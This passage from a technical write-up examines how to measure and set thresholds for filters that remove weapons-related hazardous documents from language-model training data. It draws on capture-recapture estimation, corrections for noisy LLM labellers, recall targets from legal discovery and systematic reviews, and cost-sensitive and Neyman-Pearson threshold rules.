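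All of these tests involved events more common than surviving documents. The lowest error rate that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro studied was 0.44%, more than 200 times the elusion rate in the running example. The rarest matches in the OASIS experiments were about 15 times as common as survivors. The methods should still help at a rate of 1 in 50,000, but how much will depend on whether the classifier gives most survivors a noticeably raised score.

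### Using a second filter to count the misses

Comparing two filters on the documents they flag gives only the ratio of their recalls. Capture-recapture also estimates the total number of hazardous documents, using the overlap between the filters. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was about a tenth of the population.

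For hazardous text, the developer runs filters A and B separately over the same corpus. Labelled samples of the flagged documents then show how many hazardous ones A found, how many B found and how many both found. The estimate is:

total hazardous = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

This method requires less labeling because the developer labels only flagged documents, which are relatively rich in hazardous ones, and never has to search the kept documents. But the formula assumes that A and B miss documents independently, meaning that B is just as likely to find a hazardous document that A missed as one that A found.

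The table compares two hypothetical corpora with 400,000 hazardous documents each. In both, filter A finds 90% of the hazardous documents it can recognise and filter B finds 80%. But in the right-hand column, 100,000 of the hazardous documents are in plain language that neither filter recognises.

| | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents in the corpus | 400,000 | 400,000 |
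| Found by A | 360,000 | 270,000 |
| Found by B | 320,000 | 240,000 |
| Found by both | 288,000 | 216,000 |
| Estimated total | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Estimated recall of A | 90% | 90% |
| True recall of A | 90% | 67.5% |
| Estimated recall of A and B together | 98% | 98% |
| True recall of A and B together | 98% | 73.5% |

The shared blind spot makes a combined recall of 73.5% look like 98%. This error can't be detected from the overlap, because B finds exactly 80% of what A found in both columns, and the 100,000 plain-language documents drop out of the calculation. The method will instead understate recall if the two filters specialise in different kinds of document, because their overlap will be small.

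Shared blind spots are the more likely problem for hazard filters. A blocklist and a classifier developed from the same collection of scientific papers will both tend to miss text that doesn't resemble a scientific paper. Dvořák and colleagues had this problem when searching for musical notation. Their first detector flagged about 100,000 of 4 million pages, and annotators confirmed notation on 1,507. To estimate how many pages it had missed, the researchers retrained the detector from different random starting points and found that the new versions missed 1–2% of the 1,507. They call this a lower bound because it can't include pages that every version would miss because the training data had nothing like them. They estimate that the whole system misses no more than 10%, based partly on experts' knowledge of the library.

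Two filters that work in very different ways, perhaps a classifier and a search through links and citations, would probably miss fewer of the same documents. A capture-recapture estimate from them would still be best read as an uncertain upper limit on recall.

### When the labels are wrong

The estimates so far assume that the labeller, whether a person or a model, makes no mistakes. When hazardous documents are this rare, even a very accurate labeller can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the labeller recognises every hazardous document and wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 kept documents, it would flag about 2 hazardous documents and about 100 harmless ones. A developer who counted every flagged document as hazardous would estimate about 404,000 surviving hazardous documents instead of 8,000, and a recall of 49% instead of 98%.

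Missed cases lower precision far less than false alarms do. In a medical example from *The First Positive* (2022), a condition affects 1 person in 250,000, and a test that wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 13,000 has a precision of 4.9%. If the test also misses a tenth of the people with the condition, precision falls only to 4.5%.

Hazardous documents that the labeller misses can partly cancel out in an estimate of recall. If the labeller overlooks a fifth of the hazardous documents in both the removed and the kept sample, both counts shrink by a fifth and the estimate stays the same. But the hazardous documents that got past the filter are probably harder to recognise than the ones it caught. If so, the labeller will overlook a larger share of them, and the estimate will be too high.

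The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from how the flagged documents arise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that act as labellers. Here sensitivity is the share of hazardous documents that the labeller recognises, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

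Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the example, the labeller flags 0.102% of the kept documents. Subtracting the false alarm rate of 0.1% leaves 0.002%, which is correct. But because the two rates are nearly equal, a slight error in either makes the result badly wrong. If the developer put the false alarm rate at 0.09%, the corrected figure would be about 48,000 surviving documents, and at 0.11% it would be negative.

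Knowing the false alarm rate exactly wouldn't be enough, either. In a sample of 148,000 kept documents, the labeller flags about 151, of which 3 are hazardous. The number flagged varies by chance by about 12 from one sample to the next, four times the number of hazardous documents flagged. The sample would need to contain about 10 million documents for the number of hazardous documents flagged to be twice that variation.

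The 2026 paper *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the correction also becomes unstable when the labeller is poor, because the formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false alarm rate, which is then close to zero. For surviving documents, the correction can fail even with an excellent labeller because the documents are so rare.

Several studies from 2026 ran into the limits of the correction at much higher rates than these:

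- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommended titles that were missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the labeller's error rate rested on only three labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected figures came out negative.
- *Catching One in Five* (2026) used a model to look for defects in conversations with automated agents. In one batch the model flagged nothing, so the correction could not produce a figure above zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.
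- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked its labeller on 94 negative examples and found a false alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever the apparent rate was lower than that, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero.

The last of these papers also points out that the correction assumes constant error rates across all items. That assumption is doubtful for a web corpus. A labeller that almost never flags a football report may often flag a veterinary manual, so a false alarm rate measured on one mixture of documents won't apply to another.

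*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected figure and a way to shorten it by better allocating the labels used to measure the labeller's errors. For a hazard filter, nearly all of those labels should go to harmless documents, because the false alarm rate dominates the uncertainty. By the rule of three, showing that this rate is below 0.002% would require the labeller to judge about 148,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. Even then, false hits could be as common as true ones.

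Prediction-powered inference takes another route. People label a small random sample, a model labels both that sample and a much larger one, and the analyst uses the model's labels to adjust the human result. A refined version, PPI++, has this form:

estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (model rate in the large sample − model rate in the small sample)

The analyst chooses λ, the weight given to the model's labels, to minimize the variance of the estimate. The model's error rates don't need to be known or constant, provided that the small sample is drawn at random from the same kept documents. The method helps more when the model's labels match the human ones more closely. At 50 false hits for each true one, even unlimited model labels would reduce the variance by only about 2%, so the developer would need almost as many human labels as before. If the model wrongly flagged just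 one harmless document in a million, the variance would fall by about 95%, and the developer would need only a twentieth as many human labels.

A simpler remedy is to have experts read every document the model flags, which in the sample of 148,000 means about 151 documents and perhaps a few days' work. This removes the false hits but can't recover hazardous documents that the model missed. If the model recognises 80% of hazardous documents, the rule-of-three limit rises by a quarter, and showing a recall of 98% takes about 185,000 clean draws instead of 148,000. The 80% has to hold for the hazardous documents that survive the filter, which is hard to check when there are so few to test the model on.

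The experts should also judge the documents without knowing what the model decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their answers toward it. Hiding the verdict is pointless if the experts know they receive only flagged documents, so the developer would have to mix in some unflagged ones.

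### Reporting only what the sample covers

No published hazard filter has a recall estimate of this kind, but work on decontaminating mathematics training data shows how to report one. In decontamination, developers try to remove training problems that also appear in the benchmarks they will use for testing. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared eight decontamination rules on 16 collections with about 1.67 million problems in total.

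Xin used existing software that looks for identical text, shared phrases and similar meaning to find 21,796 candidate pairs, each with a training problem and a benchmark problem. Xin divided the pairs into strata by collection, benchmark, similarity score and which rules flagged them, then sampled up to two pairs from each stratum. This gave 594 pairs, which were weighted by the inverse of their chance of selection. Two reviewers labelled every selected pair without seeing the scores, the rules' decisions or each other's answers. They agreed on 89.4%, and a separate review settled the rest.

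Before labelling began, Xin had also fixed the rule for choosing a threshold on the similarity score. Xin would take the lowest of five candidates that reached a precision of at least 90% on one part of the data, counting every uncertain case as an error. The best of the five reached only 21%, so Xin chose no threshold and reported the failure. On the other part of the data, which had collections and benchmark questions held back for testing, the same thresholds reached a precision of up to 78%. Without a rule fixed in advance, Xin could easily have lowered the target and reported one of those results.

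The best of the eight rules used a language model to judge unclear pairs one by one. On the held-back data, its precision was 98.1% and its recall was 98.2%. Xin calls the second figure "candidate-frame recall" because it covers only pairs that the matching software had proposed. Contaminated pairs that the software missed could not enter the sample, and Xin makes no claim about how many there are. In a separate check of 80 training problems, the same rule removed six, and the reviewers found no mistakes among them, though they could not settle one case. Xin warns that this doesn't show the rule makes no mistakes. By the exact formula, even six clean results would allow an error rate of up to 39%.

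The blocklist's published recall of 98% needs the same qualification, because it covers only the labelled test set.

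## Recall targets in legal discovery and systematic reviews

Lawyers and medical researchers have long estimated recall by sampling the documents they discarded. In legal discovery, each side in a lawsuit has to hand over the relevant documents the other side requests, which can mean searching millions of emails. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question before combining the results. Lawyers have often aimed for a recall of around 75% and systematic reviewers for 95%, but those targets may not suit hazard filters.

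### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well lawyers could search the documents for a large corporate lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, and IBM's STAIRS software could search them for any word or combination of words. Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each request. They read what the paralegals found, asked for further searches and stopped only when they were willing to state in writing that they were satisfied.

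The researchers then drew random samples from documents that the searches had not retrieved. The lawyers judged these without knowing that they weren't search results. Average recall over the 40 requests measured was 20%. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so the researchers sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find some. The 20% figure is therefore an upper limit, since any relevant documents elsewhere would lower it.

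Precision averaged 79%, and the lawyers may have taken this as a sign of high recall, a mistake Grossman and Cormack warn about. Blair and Maron blame the low recall on vocabulary, because a searcher has to foresee the exact words other people used. A keyword blocklist has the same weakness, although a list of 6,178 terms covers many more words than a paralegal's query.

### What courts have accepted

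In technology-assisted review, experienced lawyers label a few thousand documents, and a classifier trained on those labels scores the rest. In the two-phase version, the lawyers finish training the classifier, choose a cut-off score and read only the documents above it. This resembles a hazard filter, except that people read what the classifier flags. In the one-phase version, the classifier keeps learning and re-ranking the documents while the lawyers read, and the lawyers have to decide when to stop. A common check on both versions is the elusion test, in which lawyers label a random sample of the documents they plan to leave out and count the relevant ones.

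American courts require a search to be reasonable, not perfect, and ask whether more work would be proportionate to the value of the case. Peck (2012) applied this standard in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, in what he believed was the first judicial approval of computer-assisted review. The case was a sex discrimination suit with a collection of about three million emails. Peck wrote that no lawyer could honestly certify that a search of that size was complete, and that the rules did not require lawyers to do so.

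MSL had proposed reading and handing over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck rejected this because nobody yet knew how many important documents ranked lower. He accepted a plan with seven rounds of training, followed by a check of 2,399 randomly chosen discarded documents. The plaintiffs objected that the plan didn't state how many relevant documents the sample could contain before the search would be considered a failure. Peck replied that this was better decided later, partly because it depended on what the documents said. One highly damaging document might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing new might not matter.

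*Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation* concerned three aircraft hangars that collapsed in a snowstorm in 2010. Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* (2012) proposed a recall target of 75%. The main justification was that human reviewers had found an average of 59.3% of relevant documents in research by Grossman and Cormack. Landow estimated that having people read its two million documents would take 20,000 hours and cost $2 million.

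The judge allowed predictive coding in a one-paragraph order, reproduced in K&L Gates' *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding*. The order mentions no recall figure, so it does not endorse the target, and it leaves the other parties free to challenge the completeness of the results.

CloudNine's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* relays press reports of the results. The software flagged about 173,000 of 1.3 million documents. Roughly 80% of a sample of about 400 flagged documents were relevant, and 2.9% of a sample of the unflagged documents were possibly relevant. At those rates, the software found about 138,000 relevant documents and missed about 33,000, a recall of 81%, which exceeded the target.

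A more detailed protocol comes from a 2018 antitrust case about the price of chicken. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered any party using technology-assisted review to draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 documents that human reviewers had rejected
- 2,000 documents that the software had excluded without anyone reading them

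The party had to mix the samples and give them to a lawyer who knew the subject but not where each document came from or how anyone had labelled it. Scaling up the three results gives an estimate of recall. The opposing side then received the labels and any relevant documents the review had missed, except legally privileged ones. If the sides disagreed about whether the review was complete, Maura Grossman, a court-appointed specialist, would decide.

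Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure could be acceptable and a higher one inadequate. Adequacy also depends on whether the missed documents contain anything new or important. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) also rejects defining a finished review by a fixed recall target.

Gilbert's protocol starts with the documents that keyword searches found, on the assumption that this collection is already adequate. Its samples therefore can't reveal relevant documents that the keywords missed. The web pages used to test the blocklist have the same gap.

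### Elusion limits and AI reviewers in 2026

Some parties now agree on a numerical limit before the search begins. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes a protocol in *James v. Cerebras* that sets a maximum elusion rate of 3%, with a confidence level of 95% for sampling the discards. An elusion limit doesn't guarantee any particular recall. The search in the hangar case would have met this one with an elusion rate of 2.9%, even though it missed nearly a fifth of the relevant documents. The limit would be useless for a hazard filter, because in the running example even a filter that removed nothing would meet it.

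Language models have also begun to replace the classifier, and sometimes the human reader. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in July 2026, LinkedIn used a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, to decide which documents were relevant. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal ruling to accept such a tool for final decisions, though the plaintiffs had not challenged that use. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the plaintiffs objected to the 25 keyword searches that LinkedIn had run first and asked for elusion estimates. The judge ruled against them on both points.

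The decision is evidence that courts will accept these tools, but it provides no evidence about their recall. It is also narrow. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the decision sets no precedent and that the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* points out that the plaintiffs had to find a deficiency before they could see the quality-control figures, which are often the best evidence of one.

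A court in the same district reached a different result in *FTC v. Uber*, where the parties had not agreed on transparency rules. DISCO, a legal software company, reports that the judge ordered a sample of the non-relevant training documents after a specific challenge to the share of documents the tool marked as relevant.

### Planning the sample before the search

In the chicken case, a party whose samples showed that it had missed too many important documents had to continue the review and, where warranted, repeat the validation. Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely, because a process that stops at the first good result tends to stop when the sample happens to overstate recall (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*).

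They illustrate this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. The reviewers label a random sample before the search, then stop searching once they have found half of the sampled documents. With a sample of 10 documents from a very large collection, average recall at that point is about 45%.

Tests that reviewers pass only if a sample contains no relevant documents have the same problem. If a review has an elusion rate of 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 discards has about a 5% chance of containing no relevant documents. If the reviewers retrain the software and test again after each failure, and the retraining doesn't lower the elusion rate, they have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

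Lewis and colleagues avoid this by fixing both the sample and the stopping point in advance. Reviewers label a random sample of the whole collection before the search and count the relevant documents in it. The main search then proceeds without using these labels, and stops when it has found a set number of the relevant sample documents. For *r* relevant documents in the sample, a recall target of *t* and 95% confidence, the required number is the smallest *j* for which:

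P(X < *j*) ≥ 95%, where X follows a binomial distribution with *r* trials and success probability *t*

The table shows the results for a recall target of 80%.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the search must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

In the first row, a search with only 80% recall would have had a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of finding all 14 documents. Finding all of them is therefore good evidence that recall is higher than 80%.

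Larger samples take more work to label but allow the search to stop closer to its target. In experiments on nine categories of news stories, this usually saved more work in reading than the extra labeling added. For one category, the worst result in 100 trials required 14 times as much review with 14 relevant sample documents as with 30. Lewis and colleagues also point out that a company obliged to hand over 80% of its relevant documents gains nothing by giving its opponent 90%.

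A developer could use this rule to set the threshold of a hazard filter. For 98% recall with 95% confidence, the smallest workable sample contains 149 hazardous documents. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the developer would have to label about 149,000 documents to find them, nearly the same as the 148,000 clean draws needed to check an existing filter. The developer would then lower the threshold until the filter removed all 149. The guarantee holds only if the developer does not use the sample to train the classifier or choose between filters.

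This could remove an enormous amount of harmless text. If the classifier scored one of the 149 near zero, perhaps because it was a plain-language explanation, the threshold would have to be low enough to remove that document and everything that scored higher. A wrong label could have the same effect. A larger sample would allow a few misses and make the threshold less dependent on one odd document.

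### Systematic reviews and the 95% target

A missed study can bias the conclusion of a systematic review, so reviewers aim for higher recall than lawyers do. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* puts the general benchmark for machine-assisted screening at 95% recall or higher, which is intended to match human reviewers. Of 96 reviews that let software exclude records without a human checking them, 57 gave no rule for when to stop screening, and only seven discussed the biases or limitations of excluding records this way.

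Researchers usually judge screening software by how much reading it saves. If reviewers reach 95% recall after reading 4,000 of 10,000 records, they have saved 60% of the work. A common measure, work saved over sampling at 95% recall (WSS@95), gives 55% in this case. It subtracts five percentage points because reviewers reading in random order could skip the last 5% of records and still find 95% of the relevant ones on average.

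Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, explain why these savings can be hard to achieve in practice. Researchers testing a method on a completed review know which records are relevant, so they can see exactly when the search reached 95% recall, but in a new review they have to decide when to stop without that information.

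One approach is to estimate the number of relevant records from an initial sample and stop after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculate what would happen with 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and an initial sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases, the estimate is too low and the reviewers stop before reaching 95% recall. In 29%, it is so high that they read every record. In the remaining 23%, they reach 95% recall without reading everything.

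Their alternative is to sample near the end. Suppose reviewers have used a classifier's ranking to read 8,000 of 20,000 records and have found 480 relevant ones. If 26 or more relevant records remain among the 12,000 unread, recall is below 95%, because 480 out of 506 is 94.9%. The reviewers read the remaining records in random order and calculate the chance of finding as few relevant ones as they have if 26 remained, using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite collection without replacement. If they find no relevant records, the chance falls below 5% after about 1,300 draws, and they can stop. If they find one, they need about 2,000 draws.

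In simulations, this random-sampling test stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended. On data from completed reviews, the paper's stopping criteria reached a reliable level of recall and saved an average of 17% of the work. Software appears to save much more when researchers know the answers in advance.

When many reviews share a screening task, researchers can build one classifier for all of those reviews. Many medical reviews include only randomised trials, but these may make up as few as 7% of the records that a standard search retrieves. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, developed a classifier to identify these trials for Cochrane, an organisation that produces medical reviews. *Machine learning for identifying randomised controlled trials when conducting systematic reviews* reports that a newer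 model trained on Cochrane data had a recall of 0.99, similar to that of existing models, and saved more work than they did.

Trials are easier to find than hazardous knowledge, so 99% recall for trials doesn't show that a hazard filter could do as well. Researchers usually have good reason to describe a trial's method clearly in the abstract. Hazardous knowledge has no standard format, and an author may mention it only in passing.

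Researchers have not agreed on a single stopping rule for systematic reviews. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* recommends setting acceptable tolerances in the protocol before the review begins, but deliberately gives no general cut-off. It also proposes monitoring how much the review's conclusions change as reviewers add studies. If further studies barely change the estimated accuracy of a medical test, missing a few may not matter. The equivalent for a hazard filter would be to test the trained model for hazardous knowledge as well as count the documents the filter removed.

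### What hazard filters can borrow

Blind samples are useful for any collection. A developer could mix removed and kept documents, as Gilbert ordered, so that the experts labeling them don't know the filter's decisions. The experts should also describe any hazardous documents the filter missed, because one detailed document may matter more than several vague ones.

Developers have more reason than litigants to set their targets in advance. Judge Peck could wait to set one because the plaintiffs would see the results and the court could order more work. A developer checking its own filter has no opposing party, and may be tempted to relax the target if changing a failed filter would delay an expensive training run.

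Independent validation would partly make up for the lack of an opposing party. Gilbert's order gave the other side the relevant documents that a review had missed, but sharing missed documents about weapons would be unwise. Outside experts could instead label the sample under secure conditions and publish the counts. If the developer published nothing, critics would be in much the same position as the plaintiffs in the LinkedIn case, who could not identify a failure without the figures that might reveal it.

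The numerical targets are much harder to transfer to hazard filtering. The 75% recall target in Landow looked reasonable because human reviewers had averaged 59.3%, and the 95% benchmark for systematic reviews is also meant to match human performance. No developer would have people read a corpus of 400 million documents, so a hazard filter has no comparable human standard to meet. Developers have to set its target by weighing the harm that the documents it misses could do against the drawbacks of removing more text.

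Low prevalence also makes the usual samples too small. About 13% of the documents in the hangar case were relevant, compared with an assumed 0.1% in the running example. If a developer sampled 2,000 of the documents the filter kept, as in the chicken case, the sample would contain no hazardous documents about 36% of the time, even if the filter had missed half of all hazardous documents.

Even high recall can leave many hazardous documents in a large corpus. In the running example, 75% recall would leave 100,000, 95% would leave 20,000, and 99% would leave 4,000. Whether any of these numbers is tolerable depends on how many documents it takes to teach a model the capability, a question that lawyers and medical reviewers have not had to consider.

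False positives do less harm in both fields than in hazard filtering because people usually read what the software flags. A lawyer who finds an irrelevant email loses only the time spent reading it, whereas a hazard filter removes harmless documents from the training data without anyone noticing. People could read the 4.4 million removed documents in the running example, for about $4.4 million at the $1 per document implied by Landow's estimate or $22 million at MSL's $5. But many of the readers would need scientific training, and the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged far more documents, 34.5 million.

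Finally, a miss does a different kind of harm in hazard filtering. In a lawsuit, missing a document often doesn't matter if the other side has received another with the same information. For a hazard filter, duplication makes misses worse, because the model can still learn from one surviving copy after the filter has removed the others. But a model may learn very little from a single web page, so missing one may matter less than missing an email that could decide a lawsuit. These differences could justify a higher or lower recall target than those used in law and medicine.

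## Choosing the threshold when errors have unequal costs

To calculate the threshold, a developer needs only a classifier whose scores are accurate probabilities and a judgment of how many times worse it is to miss a hazardous document than to lose a harmless one. With these, the developer doesn't have to borrow a recall target from law or medicine. Both inputs are hard to get, however, and the published filters have set their thresholds in other ways.

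### The cost-minimising rule

Suppose the probability that a web page is hazardous is *p*. Keeping the page has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss (a false negative). Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of losing a harmless document (a false positive). Removal is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

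remove the document if *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule and pointed out that only the ratio of the costs matters, so the developer doesn't have to estimate either cost in absolute terms.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false positive | Remove documents with a probability above |
|---|---|
| One-fifteenth | 94% |
| Equal | 50% |
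| 10 times | 9% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

When misses do much more harm than false positives, the rule removes many documents that are probably harmless. Elkan notes that a bank can similarly be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, the developer should keep lowering the threshold until the next batch of documents would contain more than 99 harmless ones for each hazardous one. The precision of the whole filter will be higher than the 1% at the threshold, because precision is averaged over all the documents removed, and earlier batches contained a larger share of hazardous ones.

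The harm from an error can also differ from document to document. Approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the full amount, so the bank should use a lower threshold for blocking large payments. A hazard filter could do the same by giving each document a severity weight for how much harm it could contribute relative to others if it survived. For a document that could do ten times the usual harm, the 1% threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

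The right threshold also depends on what the developer does with flagged text. Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with what they call suppression, training the model to do worse on text from the unwanted domain. They point out that the best text for suppression need not be the text the developer should remove. Suppressing a harmless document probably does more damage than removing it, which would justify a higher threshold for suppression, but they did not test how sensitive the method is to false positives.

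The simple formula assigns no cost to correct decisions, although removing a hazardous document also removes any useful text in it. Elkan's general version accounts for this loss by using the difference in cost between removing and keeping each kind of document. Both versions add up costs one document at a time, so they assume that the harm from a surviving document doesn't depend on how many others survive.

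### Adjusting for prevalence

A classifier learns from its training set how common hazardous documents are. If they are rarer in the corpus, its scores will be too high. Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds in the corpus = odds from the score × (hazardous : harmless in the corpus) / (hazardous : harmless in the training set)

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 (34%) were hazardous. In normal use, about 11.4% of the flagged web pages it classified were hazardous, according to Llama's labels, so the correction divides the odds by about four. If a developer ran the same classifier on a whole corpus with a prevalence of 0.1%, the correction would divide the odds by about 500.

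| Score | Probability at 11.4% prevalence | Probability at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0105 | 0.26% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 16% |

The figures in the table are rough because the correction assumes that only the proportions of hazardous and harmless documents differ between the training set and the corpus. The harmless documents themselves also differ, since more than half of those in the training set were scientific papers or rewrites of them.

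Developers sometimes rebalance the training set instead, so that they can keep a threshold of 0.5. Elkan shows that for a threshold of 0.5 to have the effect of a 1% threshold, a developer would keep only one in 99 harmless training examples. He argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers produced by the standard Bayesian and decision tree methods of the time, and recommends training on the original data and then adjusting the threshold.

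### Two published thresholds

Taken literally, the threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used would imply that a miss is about 94 times as bad as a false positive. The threshold of 0.939 that Chen and colleagues used would imply that a false positive is about 15 times as bad as a miss. The two groups would then differ by a factor of more than 1,400 on how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, although both were trying to remove knowledge related to weapons.

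Prevalence alone could account for much of the gap. After the correction, a score of 0.0105 means a probability of about 0.26%, which implies that a miss is as bad as about 380 false positives, up from 94. For the other threshold, the correction could reverse the conclusion. Suppose Chen and colleagues had trained their classifier on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, and the prevalence in their corpus was 0.1%. A score of 0.939 would then mean a probability of 1.5%, and the threshold would imply that a miss is about 65 times as bad as a false positive.

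The scores may not be accurate probabilities even at the training prevalence. Elkan describes this problem in naive Bayesian classifiers, which tend to rank documents correctly but give scores too close to 0 or 1. The classifiers in the two studies are of a different kind but could have a similar problem. Also, when O'Brien and colleagues split a long document into chunks, the deciding score was the highest chunk score, not a probability for the whole document.

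Neither group derived its threshold from how harmful each kind of error is. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to err on the side of removing too much, and deliberately did little tuning to avoid overfitting. Chen and colleagues trained models on text filtered at several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%), with no significant drop on the harmless tests. They seem to have wanted a useful reduction in hazardous knowledge without a measurable loss elsewhere. That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't imply that they considered removing one harmless document as bad as missing 15 hazardous ones.

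Elkan recommends finding the threshold empirically when scores are unreliable. Suppose a developer wants to remove every document with at least a 1% chance of being hazardous. The developer labels 2,000 corpus documents with scores close to 0.9 and finds that 20 of them, or 1%, are hazardous, so 0.9 is about the right threshold for this classifier and corpus. With only 20 hazardous documents in the sample, the true share could be from about 0.6% to 1.5%, but few developers could state their costs of errors that precisely.

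### Rules that don't require costs

To put a number on C_FN, developers would have to estimate how likely someone is to misuse the model and how much one more document would help them. They can avoid this by limiting one type of error or the amount of text removed, or by maximising a score such as F1.

Neyman-Pearson classification caps one error rate and minimises the other within that limit. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two equally common classes. The cut-off that minimises total errors wrongly flags 15.9% of one class. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 1.65 lowers this to 5%. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of the same width, misses in the other class rise from 16% to 36%.

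A developer using this method has to allow for chance in the labelled sample. Suppose the developer wants a false positive rate of at most 1% and has 1,000 harmless documents that the classifier did not see in training. The obvious threshold is one that 10 of the 1,000 exceed, but the false positive rate on new documents would then be above 1% about 58% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) offers a stricter method. The developer sorts the *n* documents from lowest to highest score and uses the *k*th score as the threshold, where *k* is the smallest number for which:

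P(X ≥ *k*) ≤ 5%, where X follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and success probability 99%

Here *k* is 996, so only four of the 1,000 harmless documents may score above the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) explains that choosing the smallest such *k* keeps the other error as low as possible.

*A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) gives the smallest sample for which such a threshold exists. With α for the cap and δ for the permitted chance of exceeding it, the condition is:

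*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The developer needs 299 harmless documents, which are easy to find, to cap false positives at 1% with a 5% chance of exceeding the cap. A 2% cap on leakage takes 149 hazardous documents. As with Lewis and colleagues' stopping rule, finding those at random would mean labelling about 149,000 documents. Capping false positives therefore takes much less labelling than capping leakage, although a developer worried about weapons would usually prefer to cap leakage. Either guarantee covers only documents like those in the sample.

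Harmless documents mislabeled as hazardous make the cap stricter than the developer intended, because the developer has to lower the threshold enough to remove them too. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the method for label errors, which allows a less extreme threshold while keeping the true error rate under the cap with high probability, under certain assumptions.

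A budget for the share of text removed is simpler and useful for comparing classifiers. Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens each and found that the more accurate ones made better filters. But a budget doesn't adjust for prevalence. The running example's corpus has only 400,000 hazardous documents, so removing 5% of it, or 20 million documents, would mean that at least 98% of those removed were harmless. At a prevalence of 10%, the same budget would leave at least half of the hazardous documents in place. A fixed threshold adapts better. At a threshold of 0.5, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents but 2.02% of the more scientific annealing data.

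Maximising the F1 score also fixes a trade-off between the errors without stating it. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × hazardous documents removed / (all documents removed + all hazardous documents)

Removing one more document, with probability *p* of being hazardous, adds *p* to the expected number of hazardous documents removed and 1 to the total removed. This raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1, so the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Rathi and Radford's token classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on web text, which gives a threshold of about 45% and counts a miss as 1.2 false positives. If a classifier's best F1 were 0.2, the threshold would be 10% and a miss would count as nine false positives. The weight given to a miss therefore depends on how accurate the classifier is and how rare the hazard is, but not on how much harm a miss could do.

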